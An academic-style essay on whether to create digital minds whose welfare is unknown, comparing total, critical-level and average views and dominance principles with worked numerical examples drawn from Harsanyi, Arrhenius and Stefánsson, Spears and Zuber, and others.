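# Creating digital minds when their welfare is unknown: aggregation and the dominance principle

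## The decision to create minds whose welfare is unknown

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer and might have experiences or interests that matter for their own sake. Nobody knows whether any such mind exists yet, or what life would be like for one. So anyone who can make digital minds has to decide whether to create them without knowing if their lives would be good, bad, or empty of experience.

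The choice involves both population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of individuals exist at different levels of welfare, and decision theory, which compares options whose outcomes are uncertain. For a long time the two fields had little to do with each other. In *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, the economists Mongin and Pivato (2018) note that uncertainty has no role in the classic works on social welfare, and they credit two papers by John Harsanyi, from 1953 and 1955, with introducing it. But Harsanyi assumed a fixed population. In *Population Ethics under Risk*, the philosophers Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2019) wrote that population ethics had still largely ignored choices that leave it uncertain who will exist. Digital minds make the difficulty worse, because the chooser may know exactly how many programs will run and still not know how many welfare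 subjects there will be, meaning beings whose lives can go well or badly for them.

In a simple version of the decision, the batch case, a developer can run 1,000 identical copies of a program or none. There is a 0.3 probability that each copy has a life at welfare +10, a 0.5 probability that none of the copies is a welfare subject, and a 0.2 probability that each has a life at −10. The same outcome holds for every copy, so there is no chance of a mixed batch.

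| | Good lives (probability 0.3) | No welfare subjects (0.5) | Bad lives (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create the batch | 1,000 lives at +10 | nobody | 1,000 lives at −10 |
| Create none | nobody | nobody | nobody |

The table's rows are options, and its columns are states of the world, exactly one of which is actual. Zero welfare marks a neutral life, and all the figures are illustrative. The choice concerns a batch because software is easy to copy. Each column describes what the program would be like if someone ran it, which is a fact about the program even if nobody does. The heading "good lives" therefore makes sense even for the row in which nobody is created.

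### Whether, which way and how much

The three columns in the batch case combine several kinds of uncertainty. The most basic is whether the software would be a welfare subject at all. In *Digital Minds*, the philosophers Mogensen, Saad and Butlin point out that some theories of consciousness rule out conscious software, others allow it, and many are silent. They cite David Chalmers, who in 2023 put the chance that the language models of the time were conscious at roughly 5 to 10 percent, and thought the chance of digital minds within a decade might reach 25 percent or more. These estimates concern consciousness, which may not be the right test for whether something has welfare. On the more standard view, a welfare subject needs experiences that feel good or bad. Some philosophers think that certain kinds of agency would be enough, even without any experience.

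It is also hard to tell whether a digital mind's welfare would be positive or negative. Neuroscientists have learned a good deal about how pleasure and pain arise in brains, but Mogensen and colleagues find few theories that could identify either one in a system without an animal's anatomy. A researcher could therefore become fairly sure that a program is conscious and still not know whether its experiences are pleasant or unpleasant.

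The last unknown is the size of a digital mind's welfare, positive or negative, which could be very large. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that the human range of feeling reflects evolutionary pressures that need not apply to engineered minds. An animal can lose all its future offspring by staying a few moments in a fire, while no single meal or mating matters as much per second to its reproduction, so evolution may have favored pains more intense than pleasures. A designer could make the pleasures as strong as the worst torments, and bliss or misery further outside human experience might also be possible. A fast enough machine could also fit thousands of subjective years into one calendar year. The +10 and −10 of the batch case are small by comparison. A fuller table would have more columns (mildly good, very good, and so on), but the definitions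 below would apply unchanged.

The term "welfare uncertainty" covers all of this, and progress on one part can leave the rest unchanged. For example, Mogensen and colleagues suggest building systems that have either all of the proposed indicators of consciousness or none of them. The all-indicators design would lower the probability in the middle column of the table, but it would not show whether the probability removed belongs in the left column or the right.

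Someone deciding how to treat digital minds that already exist faces the same ignorance, but an easier comparison. Suppose the 1,000 copies are running and the question is whether to lighten their workload. There may be 1,000 subjects or none, depending on the state. But within each state, the same subjects exist whichever option the developer takes, so each one's welfare under the lighter load can be compared with its welfare under the heavier one. The decision to create the copies doesn't allow this comparison, because in the left-hand column the alternative to a life at +10 is no life, and many theorists would rather not say whether that life is a gain for the copy. For this reason, Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023), in *Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, restrict their main principle to individuals who are certain to exist.

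Mongin and Pivato note that summing welfare and averaging it give different rankings only when population size varies. The choice between these methods can therefore matter when deciding whether to create the batch, since creation can change the number of subjects within a state, which lightening the load cannot do.

### Across individuals and across states

A complete method for the batch case has two parts, an aggregation rule and a decision rule. The aggregation rule ranks outcomes by the welfare of all the individuals in them, and it applies within a single cell of the table. The total view, for example, ranks outcomes higher the larger their total welfare. The decision rule ranks options whose outcomes are uncertain, so it applies along a row. The familiar decision rule ranks options by expected value, which is the sum of the value in each state multiplied by that state's probability.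 A more cautious rule might use only the value in the worst state.

The two parts can go together in either order. Hayashi and Lombardi (2018), in *Fair social decision under uncertainty and belief disagreements*, describe an ex post approach, which aggregates across individuals within each state and then weighs the states, and an ex ante approach, which works out each individual's prospect across the states and then aggregates the prospects. It is tempting to think that the order makes no difference. The economist Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, has an example in which it makes all the difference. The climate is about to change in one of two ways: either the extreme latitudes gain and the low latitudes suffer, or the reverse. Some illustrative numbers, with the two scenarios equally likely:

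| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change: extreme latitudes | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| No change: low latitudes | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Change: extreme latitudes | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Change: low latitudes | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |

Suppose the aggregation rule scores a situation by the welfare of whoever is worst off in it. Applied within each scenario, the rule gives the changed climate a score of 1 and the unchanged one a score of 5, so the change is a disaster in every scenario. Applied to the expected welfare in the last column, it gives the changed climate 5.5 and the unchanged one 5, so the change is an improvement. Both calculations use the same probabilities and the same aggregation rule. Fleurbaey objects that the ex ante approach can count a change as harmless while also counting the result as catastrophic in every scenario.

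The total view combined with expected value gives the change a score of 11 and the status quo a score of 10 in either order. Hayashi and Lombardi cite proofs that utilitarianism is the only method of aggregation for which the two orders always agree, so requiring them to agree means giving up any concern for how welfare is distributed.

Their setting is a fixed group of individuals, and the batch case adds another problem. The ex ante approach requires a prospect for each copy. Under creation, that prospect is +10, nothing, or −10, and "nothing" is not a level of welfare. Counting it as zero is convenient, but it assumes that not existing is on a par with living a neutral life, which is part of what people disagree about.

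### Dominance and Pareto principles

We can compare some options without deciding how to weigh one state against another. The principles for these comparisons are weaker than a full decision rule, so people with quite different theories can accept them.

According to statewise dominance, one option is better than another if its outcome is at least as good in every state of the world and better in some state with positive probability. Arrhenius and Stefánsson give a two-state example about creation. Under the first option, Ann leads a life of suffering, with welfare of −100, in both states. Under the second, she leads that life in the first state and never exists in the second. Nobody else is affected. The options are equally good in the first state, and in the second state a world without Ann's suffering seems plainly better. The second option is therefore better, however small the probability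 that Ann never exists.

Fleurbaey is more cautious. His conditions rank one option strictly above another only if it is better in every state, because if the two tie in some states, the actual state may be one of those. Ties are hard to avoid with digital minds, since the options tie in the state where the copies are not welfare subjects, as long as running them affects no one else.

*Stochastic dominance.* If one option gives at least as high a probability of reaching every level of value, and a higher probability for some level, that option is better. Here only the probabilities count, and it is irrelevant which state produces which result. Gustafsson and colleagues use a case with two equally likely states:

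| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option F | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Ann does not exist, Bob 7 |
| Option G | Ann 1, Bob 9 | Ann does not exist, Bob 1 |

For Bob, G stochastically dominates F. Both guarantee him at least 1 and give him an even chance of at least 7, but only G gives him a chance of 9. G does not statewise dominate F, because in state 2 it gives him 1 while F gives him 7. When states are equally likely, we can check stochastic dominance quickly by swapping Bob's results under G, from 9 and 1 to 1 and 9, and comparing them with his 1 and 7 under F. After the swap, G is at least as good for him in both states and better in one.

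Ann exists in the same state, at the same welfare level, under F and G. This suggests a principle for comparing whole options, called individual stochastic dominance. If an option gives one person a stochastically dominant prospect and leaves everyone else's welfare unchanged in every state, it is better overall. By this principle G is better than F, because its prospect is dominant for the only person affected. But neither option stochastically dominates the other in total welfare. The totals are 2 and 7 under F and 10 and 1 under G, so G has the higher maximum but F has the better worst case.

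According to *ex ante Pareto*, an option is better overall if it gives everyone at least as good a prospect and someone a better one. "Ex ante" means before anyone learns which state is actual. Mongin and Pivato contrast this principle with an ex post version, which concerns how people fare once the uncertainty is resolved. Suppose a fair coin toss gives Ann and Bob 1 each on heads and 0 each on tails. An alternative gives Ann 1.1 and Bob 0 on heads, and the reverse on tails. Each of them then has an even chance of 1.1 instead of 1, so the alternative is better by ex ante Pareto, even though it is certain to leave one of them with nothing while the other does well. Gustafsson and colleagues discuss the version in which both prizes are 1, so that the prospects are equal, and report that several writers would still choose the option that guarantees Ann and Bob the same outcome. Gustafsson and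 colleagues' own principle for people certain to exist does not rule out that choice.

Ex ante Pareto is harder to defend when people disagree about the probabilities. In an example that Hayashi and Lombardi repeat, Amy and Bob both want to fight a duel because each is sure of winning. Their agreement gives no good reason to hold the duel, since one of them must be wrong. A laboratory's staff could similarly agree to run a batch, with half certain that the copies would feel nothing and the other half certain that they would be happy. The batch case avoids this problem by assuming a single set of probabilities, a simplification that probably favors the principle.

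### Dominance by which ranking?

The definition of statewise dominance relies on the phrase "at least as good". An aggregation rule determines what that phrase means, so changing the rule can change which option is dominant.

Suppose the developer finds a way to exclude bad lives, so that the copies either live at +10 or are not welfare subjects. Suppose also that 1,000 people already exist, each at +20 whatever happens. (The average view needs somebody to average over; for an empty world it gives no number.)

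| | Good lives | No welfare subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Create the batch: total welfare | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Create none: total welfare | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Create the batch: average welfare | 15 | 20 |
| Create none: average welfare | 20 | 20 |

Creating the batch dominates if outcomes are ranked by total welfare, but creating none dominates if they are ranked by average welfare. The critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount from the total for each welfare subject, and the result depends on that amount. With a critical level of 12, each life at +10 counts as −2, so creating none dominates. Advocates of these views can therefore all obey statewise dominance and still give the developer opposite advice.

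This applies even to Ann's case. If the only other person is at −200, the average is −200 without Ann and −150 with her. On the average view, adding her suffering therefore improves the second state, and the option that guarantees her suffering dominates. Arrhenius and Stefánsson think this is a serious objection to the average view, and it is hard to disagree. But the fault is in how the view ranks outcomes, and they accept that its extension to uncertain prospects satisfies statewise dominance. Individual stochastic dominance is harder to satisfy by switching rankings, because it starts from one person's welfare and needs no prior ranking of whole outcomes.

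How dominance applies also depends on what the description of an outcome includes. Suppose we can either create one of two equally large and equally happy populations for certain or toss a coin to decide between them. The outcomes are equally good in every state, so dominance implies that the two options are equally good. Arrhenius and Stefánsson report that many people feel the coin toss is better because it gives both groups a chance to exist. They answer that if such a chance has value, it belongs in the description of the outcome, in which case the outcomes were never equally good. Fleurbaey treats fair lotteries for prizes in the same way. This reply works, but the more we may include in an outcome, the easier it becomes to defend any choice as consistent with dominance.

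### When the choice changes the odds

Statewise dominance also requires that each state have the same probability whichever option one takes. Fleurbaey's framework builds this in by using one fixed list of probabilities for all the prospects being compared. A developer choosing between designs can easily violate this condition.

Suppose developers can choose between a careful design and a cheap one, and the savings from the cheap one add 500 units of welfare to the lives of existing people. If the copies have good lives, total welfare is 10,000 under the careful design and 10,500 under the cheap one. If they have bad lives, the totals are −10,000 and −9,500. The cheap design looks dominant because its total is 500 higher in both cases. But if the probability of good lives is 0.9 under the careful design and only 0.5 under the cheap one, the expected totals are 8,000 and 500, so following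 the dominance argument would mean choosing the design with much lower expected welfare.

Choosing columns that the decision cannot influence avoids this problem. The columns can be facts about which theory of consciousness or of pleasure is true, with each design's result entered under each theory. There will then be a column in which the careful design produces good lives and the cheap one produces bad lives, so the cheap design no longer appears to dominate. The problem does not arise when the choice is between running a given program and not running it, provided the columns describe what the program would be like if run.

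In the batch case, creation yields total welfare of +10,000 in the first state, 0 in the second and −10,000 in the third, while creating none yields 0 in all three. Creation is better in the first state and worse in the third, so neither option is statewise dominant by total welfare. Neither is stochastically dominant either. Creating none is certain to yield a total of at least 0, while creation has a 0.8 probability of doing so, but only creation has any chance of yielding 10,000. Neither kind of dominance would hold even if better engineering reduced the probability of bad lives from 0.2 to one in a million. As long as a good batch and a bad batch are both possible, a developer who ranks outcomes by total welfare needs some rule for weighing one state against another.

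## Adding up expected welfare, 1955 to 2004

One way to weigh the states is to combine the total view with expected value. In the batch case this gives 0.3 × 10,000 − 0.2 × 10,000, or +1,000, so creating the batch is better than creating none. But it is not obvious why we should add welfare rather than average it or give extra weight to the worst off. Harsanyi (1955) offered a proof in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, but people still disagree about what it establishes.

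The proof relies on expected utility theory. If a ranking of prospects satisfies four axioms, we can give every outcome a number, its utility, so that one prospect is better than another exactly when its probability-weighted mean utility is higher. The ranking must be complete (it compares any two prospects) and transitive. It must be continuous, so that for any prospect ranked between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good. And it must satisfy independence: if one prospect is better than another, adding the same chance of a third prospect to both does not change which is better. Harsanyi took his version of the axioms from the economist Jacob Marschak and thought that the one corresponding to independence was decisive.

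Harsanyi assumed that each individual's ranking and the social ranking satisfy these axioms, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. It follows that the social ranking orders prospects by a weighted sum of the individuals' expected utilities. Ex ante Pareto, which is stronger than his indifference condition, also makes all the weights positive.

### The argument for two people

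Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, derive the sum by dividing fruit between Ann and Bob. Both like bananas best and coconuts least. Ann also likes apples, and Bob likes strawberries. The task is to find the social utility of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry. (The numbers here are illustrative.)

We can set Ann's utility at 0 for a coconut and 1 for a banana. If an apple is as good for her as a 0.6 chance of a banana and a 0.4 chance of a coconut, its utility for her is 0.6. Suppose the same method gives a strawberry a utility of 0.5 for Bob. We can likewise set the social scale at 0 when both get coconuts and 1 when both get bananas. Suppose an outcome where one gets a banana and the other a coconut scores 0.5, whoever gets the banana.

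If Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a coconut, ex ante Pareto implies that only Ann's ranking matters, because Bob gets a coconut in every case we need to compare. The outcome is exactly as good as a 0.6 chance of "banana for Ann, coconut for Bob" and otherwise coconuts for both. Its social utility is therefore 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. By the same reasoning, a coconut for Ann and a strawberry for Bob has a social utility of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25.

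The last step compares two coin tosses:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss | Ann apple, Bob strawberry | Ann coconut, Bob coconut |
| Second toss | Ann apple, Bob coconut | Ann coconut, Bob strawberry |

In each toss, Ann has an even chance of an apple and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry, so by ex ante Pareto the tosses are equally good. The second toss has an expected social utility of half of 0.3 plus half of 0.25, which is 0.275. In the first toss, tails has a social utility of 0, so heads must have a social utility of 0.55, the sum of 0.3 and 0.25, to give the same expected value. With other numbers the total would differ but still be a weighted sum of Ann's utility and Bob's.

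This last step relies on ex ante Pareto, and the derivation fails without it. The egalitarian objection described earlier applies here, because only the second toss is certain to leave Ann and Bob unequal.

The argument also assumes that any outcome for Ann can be combined with any outcome for Bob. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think this is harmless, because ethics can consider cases that are merely possible. For digital minds, we have to imagine a case other than the batch, because the second toss requires one copy to do well while another does badly, which can't happen in the batch. The comparison still makes sense, because a developer could treat two copies differently.

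A more serious limit is that, as Mongin and Pivato explain, the theorem holds under risk, where everyone works with the same given probabilities, but not under uncertainty in the ordinary sense. The theorem covers the batch case because the probabilities there are stipulated, but it would not cover real disputes over whether a program is conscious.

### What the sum leaves open

The theorem allows very unequal weights. A banana for Ann alone could score 0.9 and a banana for Bob alone 0.1, and the derivation would still be valid. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk equalize the weights with a principle of impartiality, on which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. To apply this principle, we must be able to say when two individuals are at the same level.

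Harsanyi thought comparisons of different people's welfare had a basis in inductive logic. He argued that if two people do not differ in any way we can observe, it is arbitrary to suppose that one gets more satisfaction than the other from the same situation. He considered the inference to equal satisfaction weaker when the two people do differ. Two copies of one program are an ideal example of the first case. But a copy and a human differ in nearly everything, so Harsanyi's reasoning helps little in weighing the copies' welfare against that of the people who run them.

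Utility may also differ from welfare. Amartya Sen objected that the theorem adds up numbers constructed from rankings of gambles, and that nothing in it makes those numbers measure how well someone's life goes. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report that economists who already rejected utilitarianism tended to endorse his critique without examining it further, but the objection is sound as far as it goes. Suppose utility is the square root of welfare. Two people at welfare 5 then have a total utility of about 4.5, while one at 10 and one at 0 have about 3.2, even though total welfare is the same. The theorem is compatible with ranking outcomes this way, which is a form of prioritarianism because it gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off.

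Gustafsson and Kowalczyk concede Sen's point and say that Bernoulli's hypothesis would close the gap. On this hypothesis, one prospect is better for a person than another exactly when its expected welfare is higher. It implies that keeping what you have is no better for you than an even chance of doubling your welfare or losing all of it, which the philosopher John Broome found implausible at first sight. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defense. Given impartiality, the theorem requires everyone to have the same attitude to risk, and risk neutrality seems privileged because it is symmetrical. That may be a reason to choose neutrality if we have to choose some attitude, but it is a weak reason to think that neutrality is correct.

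Finally, the theorem gives no basis for choosing between total and average welfare. Harsanyi remarked that the two give the same ranking, which is true for the fixed population he assumed.

### Diamond's coin toss

The economist Peter Diamond accepted independence for individuals but rejected it for society. He explained his objection in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (Diamond, 1967), a comment on Harsanyi's paper. Suppose the government has one indivisible good and can either give it to A or toss a fair coin to decide whether A or B gets it. Giving it to A and giving it to B are equally good, so independence implies that the coin toss is exactly as good as either. Many people think the toss is better, because it gives both of them a fair chance.

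According to *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992), Harsanyi replied that lotteries do not make an allocation fairer, and that even if they did, genes and the accidents of life are already distributed by lottery. Suppose genetic engineers could reshuffle everyone's genes at random. If lotteries were valuable for their fairness, this might seem an improvement, but hardly anyone thinks it would be. In the abstract of *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, Harsanyi (1978) still calls the rationality axioms "absolutely inescapable" for policy decisions.

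Diamond's view also seems to require endless tossing. Once the coin has picked A, the government can again either give A the good or toss for it, so by the same reasoning it should toss again. Epstein and Segal answer that B has had a fair chance by then, and the two claims are no longer equal. They develop a family of rules that favor the toss, one of which multiplies the two people's expected utilities. If each has utility 1 without the good and 2 with it, giving the good to A scores 2 × 1 = 2, and the toss scores 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

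To avoid the second toss, their rule has to adjust people's weights according to their earlier chances, so the ranking of what to do now depends on lotteries that are already over. The rule also violates statewise dominance by its own ranking of outcomes. Suppose tossing the coin slightly damages the good, so that the winner's utility rises to 1.9 instead of 2. Whoever wins, the outcome scores 1.9, which is worse than the 2 from giving the intact good to A. But the toss as a whole scores 1.45 × 1.45, or about 2.1, so the rule ranks it higher even though its outcome is certain to be worse. Diamond's defenders can avoid this violation by counting the fair chance as part of the outcome, but then, as already described, dominance rules out less.

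The objection has less force in the batch case, because the outcome is the same for all the copies and nobody with a claim to a fair chance exists before the program runs.

### Populations of different sizes

To apply Harsanyi's approach to creation, we need to know what an extra life adds to an outcome. The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson gave a general answer in 1998, which Spears and Zuber (2021), in *Foundations of Utilitarianism under Risk and Variable Population*, take as their starting point. In its simplest form, the value of an outcome is

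V = (u₁ − c) + (u₂ − c) + … + (uₙ − c),

where n is the number of welfare subjects in the outcome, u₁ to uₙ are their levels of welfare, and c is a fixed critical level. Prospects are better the higher the expected value of V. If c is 0, this is the total view combined with expected value. If c is positive, a life has to be better than neutral by that amount before adding it improves the outcome. Broome defended a rule of the same form in his book *Weighing Lives* (2004), where he called c the neutral level.

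The more general version transforms welfare before adding it, replacing each u − c with g(u) − g(c) for some increasing function g. If g is concave, meaning it flattens as welfare rises, the rule gives priority to the worse off.

The traditional argument for adding in this way relies on separability, which implies that our choices should not depend on how many people lived in the distant past, or how happy they were, if nothing we do affects them. Choosing by average welfare violates this, since a large and happy ancient population would raise the average that a new life has to meet. If we choose by total welfare, their contribution is the same for every option, so it cancels when we compare them.

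Spears and Zuber reach the rule without assuming either separability or ex ante Pareto. Given some basic axioms that are standard in the field, they show that it is equivalent to a principle about who should get the better life: when two possible people differ in how likely they are to exist, it is better for the likelier one to have the higher welfare if he or she exists. Their example has four equally likely states, with a dash where the person does not exist:

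| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option W: Ann | 2 | 2 | – | – |
| Option W: Bob | – | – | – | 1 |
| Option W: Cal | – | 1 | – | – |
| Option Z: Ann | 2 | – | – | – |
| Option Z: Bob | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Option Z: Cal | – | 1 | – | – |

(The names are added here.) Ann would have the better life, and W gives her the higher chance of existing. Both options have an expected population of one, so any critical level subtracts the same amount from each. The expected sum of welfare is 1.5 under W and 1.25 under Z, so the rule ranks W higher. Spears and Zuber contrast this with an egalitarian rule that ranks Z higher because Ann and Cal might exist together under W with unequal welfare. Choosing Z would mean giving up some of the chance of a better life to avoid an inequality.

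The principle applies to digital minds if we count a program without welfare as nobody, as the batch case does. Suppose a developer will run two programs, one with a 0.5 probability of being a welfare subject and the other with a 0.1 probability. The developer can give one program conditions that would give a welfare subject a welfare of 8, and the other program conditions that would give it 4. The expected sum is 4.4 if the likelier subject gets the better conditions and 2.8 if the other program gets them.

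A second theorem by Spears and Zuber replaces this principle with two others. One is that the ranking should not depend on individuals who are certain to exist and whose welfare is fixed. The other is that the ranking should be risk-neutral about population size when everyone has the same welfare, so 10 billion lives at some level are exactly as good as an even chance of 5 billion or 15 billion lives at that level. Averaging satisfies the second principle too, since all these populations have the same average. Together, the two principles lead to the critical-level rule.

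Expected utility is less essential than Harsanyi's proof suggests. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, start with a single ranking of the prospects an individual might face, which already includes comparisons between people. They prove that any such ranking determines exactly one social ranking that satisfies three axioms related to Pareto and impartiality. For a fixed population, the individual ranking need not satisfy independence, continuity or even completeness. When population size varies, they need only one mild condition on how the individual ranking treats the possibility of not existing. The method is therefore still available to someone who thinks that, for a copy, a life at +10 is neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as no life, although the social ranking may then fail to compare some options.

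Diamond would still object, because the resulting rankings give no weight to fair chances. They can also look quite unlike a sum, and McCarthy and colleagues recommend keeping the word "utilitarian" for those that satisfy a strong form of independence. But McCarthy and colleagues also prove that, under some common background assumptions, a social ranking of this kind that respects stochastic dominance must rank prospects by expected total utility. A theorist who gives up expected utility but keeps stochastic dominance may therefore still have to rank prospects this way.

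### The batch case

Each copy in the batch has an expected welfare of 0.3 × 10 − 0.2 × 10, or +1. The critical level, c, is subtracted only if the copy is a welfare subject, which has a probability of 0.5, so it lowers the expected value of each copy by 0.5c. The value of creating N copies is then N × (1 − 0.5c), compared with 0 for creating none.

| Critical level | Value per copy | 1,000 copies | 1,000,000 copies |
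|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | +1,000 | +1,000,000 |
| 1 | +0.5 | +500 | +500,000 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −500 | −500,000 |

Creating the copies is worse than not creating them if c exceeds 2, which is a copy's expected welfare given that it is a welfare subject. Doubt about whether the copies are welfare subjects doesn't change this threshold. If the probabilities were 0.06 for good lives, 0.9 for no welfare subjects and 0.04 for bad lives, each copy would add 0.2 in expectation and the expected deduction would be 0.1c, so the threshold would still be 2. A developer who thinks the program is probably not conscious has less at stake, but has no reason to expect a different answer.

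The number of copies doesn't affect the sign either, as long as nobody else is affected. But if c is 3 and running the program brings existing people a fixed benefit of 500, creating fewer than 1,000 copies is better than creating none, and creating more than 1,000 is worse.

With c at 0, moving 0.05 of probability from good lives to bad ones removes the entire advantage of creation, and moving 0.1 turns +1,000 into −1,000. Nobody can estimate these probabilities that precisely. The stakes grow in proportion to the number of copies, while the evidence about their welfare stays the same, so for a million copies the same error would change expected welfare by a thousand times as much.

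A concave g can also reverse the result. If g(u) is 1 − e^(−u/10), which is 0 for a neutral life, and c stays at 0, a life at +10 counts as about +0.63 and a life at −10 as about −1.72. The expected value per copy is then about −0.15, so creation is worse even without a critical level. The +1,000 therefore depends on Bernoulli's hypothesis, or on another assumption that makes a unit of welfare count equally at every level.

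### Why the rule respects dominance

When there are finitely many states, each with a finite value, the expected sum satisfies both kinds of dominance over its own ranking of outcomes. For statewise dominance, the difference in expected sum between two options is the sum, over the states, of each state's probability times the difference in V. If one option is at least as good in every state, no term is negative. If it is also better in a state with positive probability, at least one term is positive, so its expected sum is higher.

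A prospect that stochastically dominates another has a higher expected value. When the possible values are listed from lowest to highest, the expected value is the lowest value plus, for each step up the list, the size of the step times the probability of getting at least that far. With c at 0, the possible values in the batch case are −10,000, 0 and 10,000. Creation reaches 0 or more with probability 0.8 and reaches 10,000 with probability 0.3, so its expected value is −10,000 + 0.8 × 10,000 + 0.3 × 10,000, or +1,000, as before. Raising either probability without lowering the other raises the expected value. If better engineering cut the chance of bad lives from 0.2 to 0.15 and left the chance of good lives at 0.3, the new prospect would stochastically dominate the old one, and its expected value would rise to 1,500.

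The same reasoning works for any critical level and any increasing g, because it doesn't depend on the form of V. It requires the expected values to exist, and they may not exist when the possible numbers of minds have no upper bound. When they do exist, the rule never contradicts dominance, and it also ranks options that dominance leaves unranked. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber argue in the opposite direction, from dominance principles to addition.

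### The repugnant conclusion

The best-known problem with adding welfare is what the philosopher Derek Parfit named the repugnant conclusion in 1984. On the total view, for any population of people with excellent lives, there is a better, larger population in which everyone's life is barely worth living. A thousand copies at +10 have a total welfare of 10,000, so a little over a million copies at +0.01 would be better. This is usually a thought experiment for human populations, but a developer with enough hardware could face this choice between running a few copies well and running very many with minimal resources each.

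A positive critical level avoids the repugnant conclusion, since lives at +0.01 then count against the larger population. But it implies what Arrhenius and Stefánsson call the very sadistic conclusion, that for any population of people with lives not worth living, there is a worse one in which every life is worth living. With c at 2, a thousand lives at −10 have a value of −12,000 and 12,001 lives at +1 have a value of −12,001, so the rule ranks the thousand miserable lives above the larger number of mildly good ones. Arrhenius and Stefánsson think the alternatives to the total view have implications that are arguably at least as counterintuitive as the repugnant conclusion, and this one seems to me clearly worse.

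Critical levels do not remove the problem once outcomes are uncertain. A developer might have to choose between creating 1,000 lives at +10 for certain and taking a gamble with a 0.999 probability of 1,000 lives at −10 and a 0.001 probability of 1.2 million lives at +20. On the total view, the certain option is worth 10,000 and the gamble about 14,000. With a critical level of 2, they are worth 8,000 and about 9,600. Both views therefore favour the gamble, although it will almost certainly produce a thousand bad lives. Arrhenius and Stefánsson prove general results of this kind for the total, average and critical-level views. They consider the reply that the fault lies with expected utility theory, which allows a large enough prize to outweigh any risk. They accept that the structure is the same, but answer that the cases still count against the total view, because its handling of bad lives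 had seemed to be one of its strengths. The reply does suggest that a different decision rule might help. A rule that gave less weight to improbable prizes could reject the gamble and still add up welfare within each possible outcome.

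## Average welfare and the two dominance conditions, 1984 to 2023

The repugnant conclusion arises because a large enough number of lives can make up for low quality. Ranking outcomes by average welfare prevents this, since 1,000 copies at +10 then rank above any number of copies at +0.01. Another attraction of the average view, mentioned by the philosopher Christian Tarsney in *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism*, is that selfish people would choose it behind a veil of ignorance that hides who they will be. Anyone with an equal chance of being each member of a population has an expected welfare equal to its average. The ecologist Garrett Hardin defended the view in 1968, and Harsanyi did in 1977.

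Parfit argued against averaging in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. If only the average matters, a single person with welfare 10.1 is better than a billion people at 10. Adding bad lives can also raise the average. Adding a million people at −99 would improve a world with one person at −100, even if that person's welfare fell to −101. Parfit also discussed the Egyptology objection. Averaging violates separability, so a couple would have to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were before deciding whether to have a child.

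The philosopher Kalle Grill proposed in 2023 to avoid the Egyptology objection by averaging welfare within each generation and adding up the averages. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears reply in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (2023) that the value of adding a life then still depends on other lives that seem irrelevant. The sum of averages can also rise when everyone is worse off. Suppose one generation has two people with welfare 10 and 4, and the next has one person with welfare 1. The averages are 7 and 1, which sum to 8. If the person at 4 is instead born slightly later, into the second generation, and everyone's welfare is 0.1 lower, the averages are 9.9 and 2.4, which sum to 12.3.

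Plain averaging also leads to what Arrhenius and Stefánsson call the sadistic conclusion, that it can be better to add people with bad lives than people with good ones. If 1,000 people have welfare of +20, adding one life at −10 lowers the average to 19.97, while adding 1,000 lives at +10 lowers it to 15. This can happen however terrible and numerous the bad lives are, provided the existing happy population is large enough.

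Averaging also does not fully avoid the repugnant conclusion, even though avoiding it was part of averaging's appeal. Spears and Budolfson, in *Repugnant conclusions*, show that every rule they consider, whether or not it adds up welfare, leads to some slightly modified form of that conclusion. Averaging does so when other people already exist. If 1,000 people live at −10 whatever happens, adding 1,000 copies at +10 raises the average to exactly 0, while adding slightly more than a million copies at +0.01 raises it above 0.

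### Two averages under uncertainty

When the number of welfare subjects is uncertain, there are two natural ways to average welfare. The expected-average rule averages welfare within each state, then takes the probability-weighted mean of those averages. The pooled-average rule divides the expected sum of welfare by the expected number of welfare subjects.

The veil of ignorance can support maximizing either the expected average or the pooled average, depending on whether the person behind it is sure to exist. If she will exist whichever state is actual, with an equal chance of being anyone in it, she should maximize the expected average. If she could instead be any of the possible people in any state, and so is more likely to exist if the actual state is populous, she should maximize the pooled average.

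To apply either rule to the batch case, we again need some existing people. Suppose 1,000 people live at +4 whatever happens:

| If the developer creates the batch | Good lives (0.3) | No welfare subjects (0.5) | Bad lives (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 14,000 | 4,000 | −6,000 | 5,000 |
| Number of welfare subjects | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Average welfare | 7 | 4 | −3 | 3.5 |

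Creating the batch lowers the expected average from 4 to 3.5 and the pooled average from 4 to about 3.33 (5,000/1,500). Both rules therefore rank creating the batch below not creating it. The total view ranks creating it higher, because the expected total rises from 4,000 to 5,000.

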